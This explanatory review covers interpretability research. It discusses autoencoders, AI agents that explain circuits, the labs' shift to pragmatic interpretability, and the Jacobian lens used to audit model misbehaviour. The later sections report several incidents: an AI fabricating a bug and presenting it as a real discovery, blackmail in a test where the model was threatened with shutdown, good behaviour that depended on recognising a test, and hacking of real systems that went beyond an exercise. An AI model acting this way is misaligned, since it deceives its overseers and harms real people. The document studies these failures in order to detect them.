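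Averaging weakens signals that come and go and keeps those that persist, such as topic and tone. In one example, a recorded chatbot reply gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). When Der and colleagues ran this reply through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the turn-level features included one for wrong answers to such puzzles. The features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and numerical reasoning, and none reflected the mistake. The researchers picked this example for its contrast after browsing held-out replies, so it doesn't show how often the method helps. Qwen only read the reply, so the feature can't show what caused the mistake.

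Averages also lose detail. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing zero everywhere. The turn-level autoencoder had an error of 0.097 on averaged activations but 1.8 on the activations of individual tokens. A combined version with both kinds of feature had errors of 0.116 and 0.167, respectively. Averaging also gives every token equal weight, although models sometimes store important information at one position. The plan for "rabbit", for example, was active on a single line break. In a turn of 200 tokens, a feature with a strength of 10 on one token and zero elsewhere would average only 0.05.

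*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) narrows the problem in another way, by comparing a base model with a version trained to reason. Its graphs are smaller because they include only features for the difference between the two, not for the base model's own computation. But they can't explain a behaviour that the base model already had, and they still end in the scores for particular tokens.

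### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Much of the remaining work is labelling parts, guessing what they do together and designing tests. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave this work to AI agents. Their system, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It examines the component's activity, proposes a role, then writes and runs code for an edit that could refute the proposal. If the proposal fails, it tries again.

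They tested it on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to run known programs, such as counting or sorting. The correct explanations were therefore available, and the agents were unlikely to have read them. The agents had to assign each of 163 components to one of five categories, describe its role, and work out the overall task from examples and their findings.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
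|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The figures for categories overstate how well the agents did, because 72 of the 163 components belong to a single category, and an agent that always chose that category would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents did only moderately well on them. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but failed more often at testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they never reached a conclusion. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

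Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. The agents may have learned about this circuit in training, a risk that the artificial circuits largely avoid.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows how serious the risk of memorisation is. The researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the indirect-object circuit from memory. During the experiments it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original terms, so readers wouldn't have noticed. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one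 without running any experiments.

To test how much the agent relied on evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results for indirect objects with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was scrambled, and then it dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent wasn't working from memory alone. Its steady accuracy before the drop is harder to interpret, because it may have filled the gaps from memory or still been able to detect the real pattern through the noise.

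Running experiments didn't clearly help either. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each component but did no better overall than a single request that gave Claude a fixed set of results to interpret. Comparing final answers doesn't measure how carefully an agent investigated, and the published answers aren't always right. One head in a small Pythia model had the label "previous token", but the researchers found that on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

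The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads and checked whether those an agent had grouped together were interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the indirect-object circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. In four of the five circuits they tested this way, groups with higher scores tended to match the published ones better. The test doesn't check whether an agent has correctly described the job that the heads in a group do.

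## Should researchers keep seeking full mechanisms or use coarser tools?

AI agents can't yet explain circuits reliably, and some researchers doubt that explaining circuits should be the main goal. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. A researcher at OpenAI argued for continuing that work. Others think models are too complex to have mechanisms that people could understand. To study more than narrow behaviours, researchers could improve the search for mechanisms until it works on broader behaviours, or use tools that don't need a mechanism.

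### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its focus. It now tries to solve specific problems that it considers important for making artificial general intelligence go well, prefers those where it has an advantage over other researchers, and judges its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described working on proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for a larger safety problem.

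If a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs, a proxy task might be to detect such answers in new conversations. A tool would succeed if it did this better than simpler methods, even if nobody could say which heads were involved. Sparse autoencoders have already done badly on a similar test. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind researchers cut back their work on autoencoders in March 2025 after disappointing results, which included doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

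Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of models by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, but at several levels of abstraction.

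Lindsey's most urgent reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and developers need to explain why. In the "streetlight" studies, researchers could choose easier tasks with templates or one-word answers, but they can't do that with these problems.

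### The case for full mechanisms

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares the choice to two ways of finding a software bug. Printing a few values, rerunning the program and guessing may give the programmer a misleading picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The essay argues that mechanisms should help most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming (hiding its aims from its developers).

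The essay also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether a new design will break it. If they only know that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it fails.

The essay also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, for example with causal scrubbing. The strongest tests they can devise currently give every method a score of zero, so they use weaker ones. The essay treats this as room for improvement and cites the weight-sparse transformers as progress. Their circuits explain a behaviour with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels between them. But the essay acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than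 those in the published circuits. It suggests an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, as the next goal.

One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because a model absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold. Even answering one question with certainty would require proving that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The reader saw little difference between settling for a well-supported answer and taking the pragmatic approach. The reader had once been more hopeful about getting well-supported answers, but thought self-repair and negative heads made this hard in practice. The reader still wanted the ambitious work to continue, since it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to future systems.

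Another reader made what may be the best argument for seeking full mechanisms. If developers retrain a model whenever a deception detector fires, training rewards any deception the detector misses, so the detector becomes less useful the more they rely on it. If they understood what caused the deception, they could correct it directly. This argument depends on developers gaining that understanding in time, which the reader thought might happen if advanced AI is more than a few years away or if AI can do much of the research.

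Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the complaint that interpretability has achieved nothing. For example, he notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. He concedes much more on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not analyse circuits or activations.

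Circuit methods struggle with broad behaviours such as sycophancy. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

### Are there simple mechanisms to find?

AI Frontiers doubts that more time would help, arguing that a large model is a complex system with countless weak interactions between its parts, and that scientists don't understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to describe the model, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A short explanation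 might still capture the main patterns, but it would leave out the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

The argument from size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but a single behaviour may still have one. Researchers explained modular addition in four steps, for example. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. The explanation of Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads partly failed on questions that used random letters as labels.

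Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. A deterministic system can still be too complicated to understand. But researchers can rerun a model exactly and edit any number in it, so they can run far better experiments than biologists can.

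The two sides disagree about whether models contain explanations that people can understand. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They present it as a conjecture and argue that the field can succeed only if it is true. The evidence so far varies by task. Modular addition supports the assumption, while the failure to explain how neurons store which sport an athlete plays counts against it. Cammarata is more hopeful because he finds most neurons readable.

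AI Frontiers recommends working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to steer models. Steering also has limits, since vectors for different traits often interfere with each other. Still, one of the most useful tools of 2026 fits this top-down approach fairly well.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens turns a model's intermediate activations into a ranked list of words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how much more likely an activation makes the model to produce each token in the vocabulary, immediately or later in the text.

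If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and position, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream there and at later positions. A Jacobian is the matrix that lists these small effects. On a single prompt, they depend heavily on what the model happens to be doing, so the researchers averaged them over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

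Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The model uses the matrix W_U to convert its final stream into logits, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes a direction means the same thing in every layer. The two tools agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives sensible words in much earlier layers. A probe, by comparison, measures only the one concept a researcher has chosen and labelled.

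One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In a hypothetical example, strengths of 2.0 for "spider" and 0.3 for "ant" would become 0.3 and 2.0. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

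Swaps of the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, so the animal seems to be a separate step, rather than the "spider" direction simply including some of the answer "8". On 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens captures only a small part of each activation. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built another representation of the unspoken step by averaging activations, then split it in two. The part that a few lens directions could express accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

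The attribution graph for Dallas and Austin supported a similar claim about an unspoken step. It also showed which features led to "Texas" and which features "Texas" affected. The lens can't show these links for "spider", but with it researchers don't have to build a new graph or group features by hand for each prompt.

### What a word in the readout means

A word can appear in the lens readout even when the model isn't using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with several tasks and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French".

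| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all these kinds of task, but only the first three answers depended on it. The pattern held across eight passages.

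The model can also use information that never appears in the lens's readout. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the readout showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The researchers suggest that the model uses these word-like representations to report something or reason flexibly, and bypasses them for routine processing. They can't predict which kind of processing a new task will involve. The lens might miss a harmful behaviour if training had made it routine.

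The readout is also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. Some readouts make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the problem to token positions whose gradients are very noisy. Their version sorts activations into groups, then calculates a Jacobian and learns a weight for each group, mostly to discard the bad ones. In their tests, this version revealed intermediate steps more reliably.

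### Internal evidence about misbehaviour

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to several cases from the company's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, an internal coding session, the model failed to find a kernel bug it had been asked to look for, so it inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. Anyone who checked the code could see that the report was false, but the lens helped the researchers investigate whether the model represented the bug as fake when it acted.

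"Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything that hinted at deception, and stayed while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and making another honest attempt. This makes an innocent mistake unlikely. It doesn't show why the model chose to fabricate a bug, and without an edit, the readouts can't show whether "panic" had any effect.

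The researchers tested an edit on Sonnet 4.5. In the invented scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. "Leverage" appeared in the readout as the model read about the affair, but "fake" and "fictional" also appeared near the start. The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

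So the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, and its normal answers could not have shown this. It still refused in most of the edited runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing 28 directions may also have disturbed other processing, so the 7 per cent blackmail rate in these runs is a poor estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company.

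A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

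*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

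This outside evidence shows that the model's excuse was bad and that the model could give a better answer. It does not show whether the model represented its targets as real while attacking them, or whether the excuse influenced the attack at all. Lindsey considers such questions natural for interpretability and says the team has put considerable effort into this investigation and others.

A word list alone might not show what a word refers to. Researchers took "fake" to refer to the scenario in the blackmail test, to the bug in the coding session, and, in another audit, to search results that an auditor had made up. If "fake" appeared in a readout from the Mythos 5 attack, it could refer to supposedly simulated people or to the accounts the model had just created. The lens doesn't show which words belong together, so researchers would need an edit that distinguishes between these two interpretations.

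### One behaviour in depth or many at once

Researchers have to find an incident before they can investigate it. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Nobody could study circuits in that many transcripts. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer for each activation, so developers could run it on large numbers of transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to read.

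Some evidence suggests that this would catch hidden problems. Anthropic tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One cheated on coding tasks, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its readouts even on ordinary coding requests. The other secretly tried to please reward models, and "reward" and "bias" appeared even when a user asked for 17 times 23. Almost none of these words appeared in the readouts of comparison models.

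The researchers knew what was wrong with both models when they chose which words to count. They also used too few prompts, only 40 for the first model, to measure a low rate of false alarms. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag 481,000 of Anthropic's transcripts.

A circuit can support more exact claims than the lens, but about far fewer prompts. The weight-sparse model's bracket circuit, for example, let researchers predict a specific mistake. The lens has led to one successful prediction about a much broader behaviour. The prediction was that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption.

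The Jacobian lens paper trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone paused a task and asked for one, then tested it without asking. In 27 transcripts where an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model had to write a progress report. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, with 100 role-plays that included a hidden instruction to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar edit raised it to 0.23.

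The researchers found a cause of the change in these answers, which are whole reports and replies, without tracing a circuit. They still don't know how the ethical concepts enter the activations or which parts of the model turn them into a more honest report. They also don't claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to show that a model is safe. To know when a clean readout is reassuring, developers would have to understand the model's mechanisms well enough to know which computations bypass the lens.
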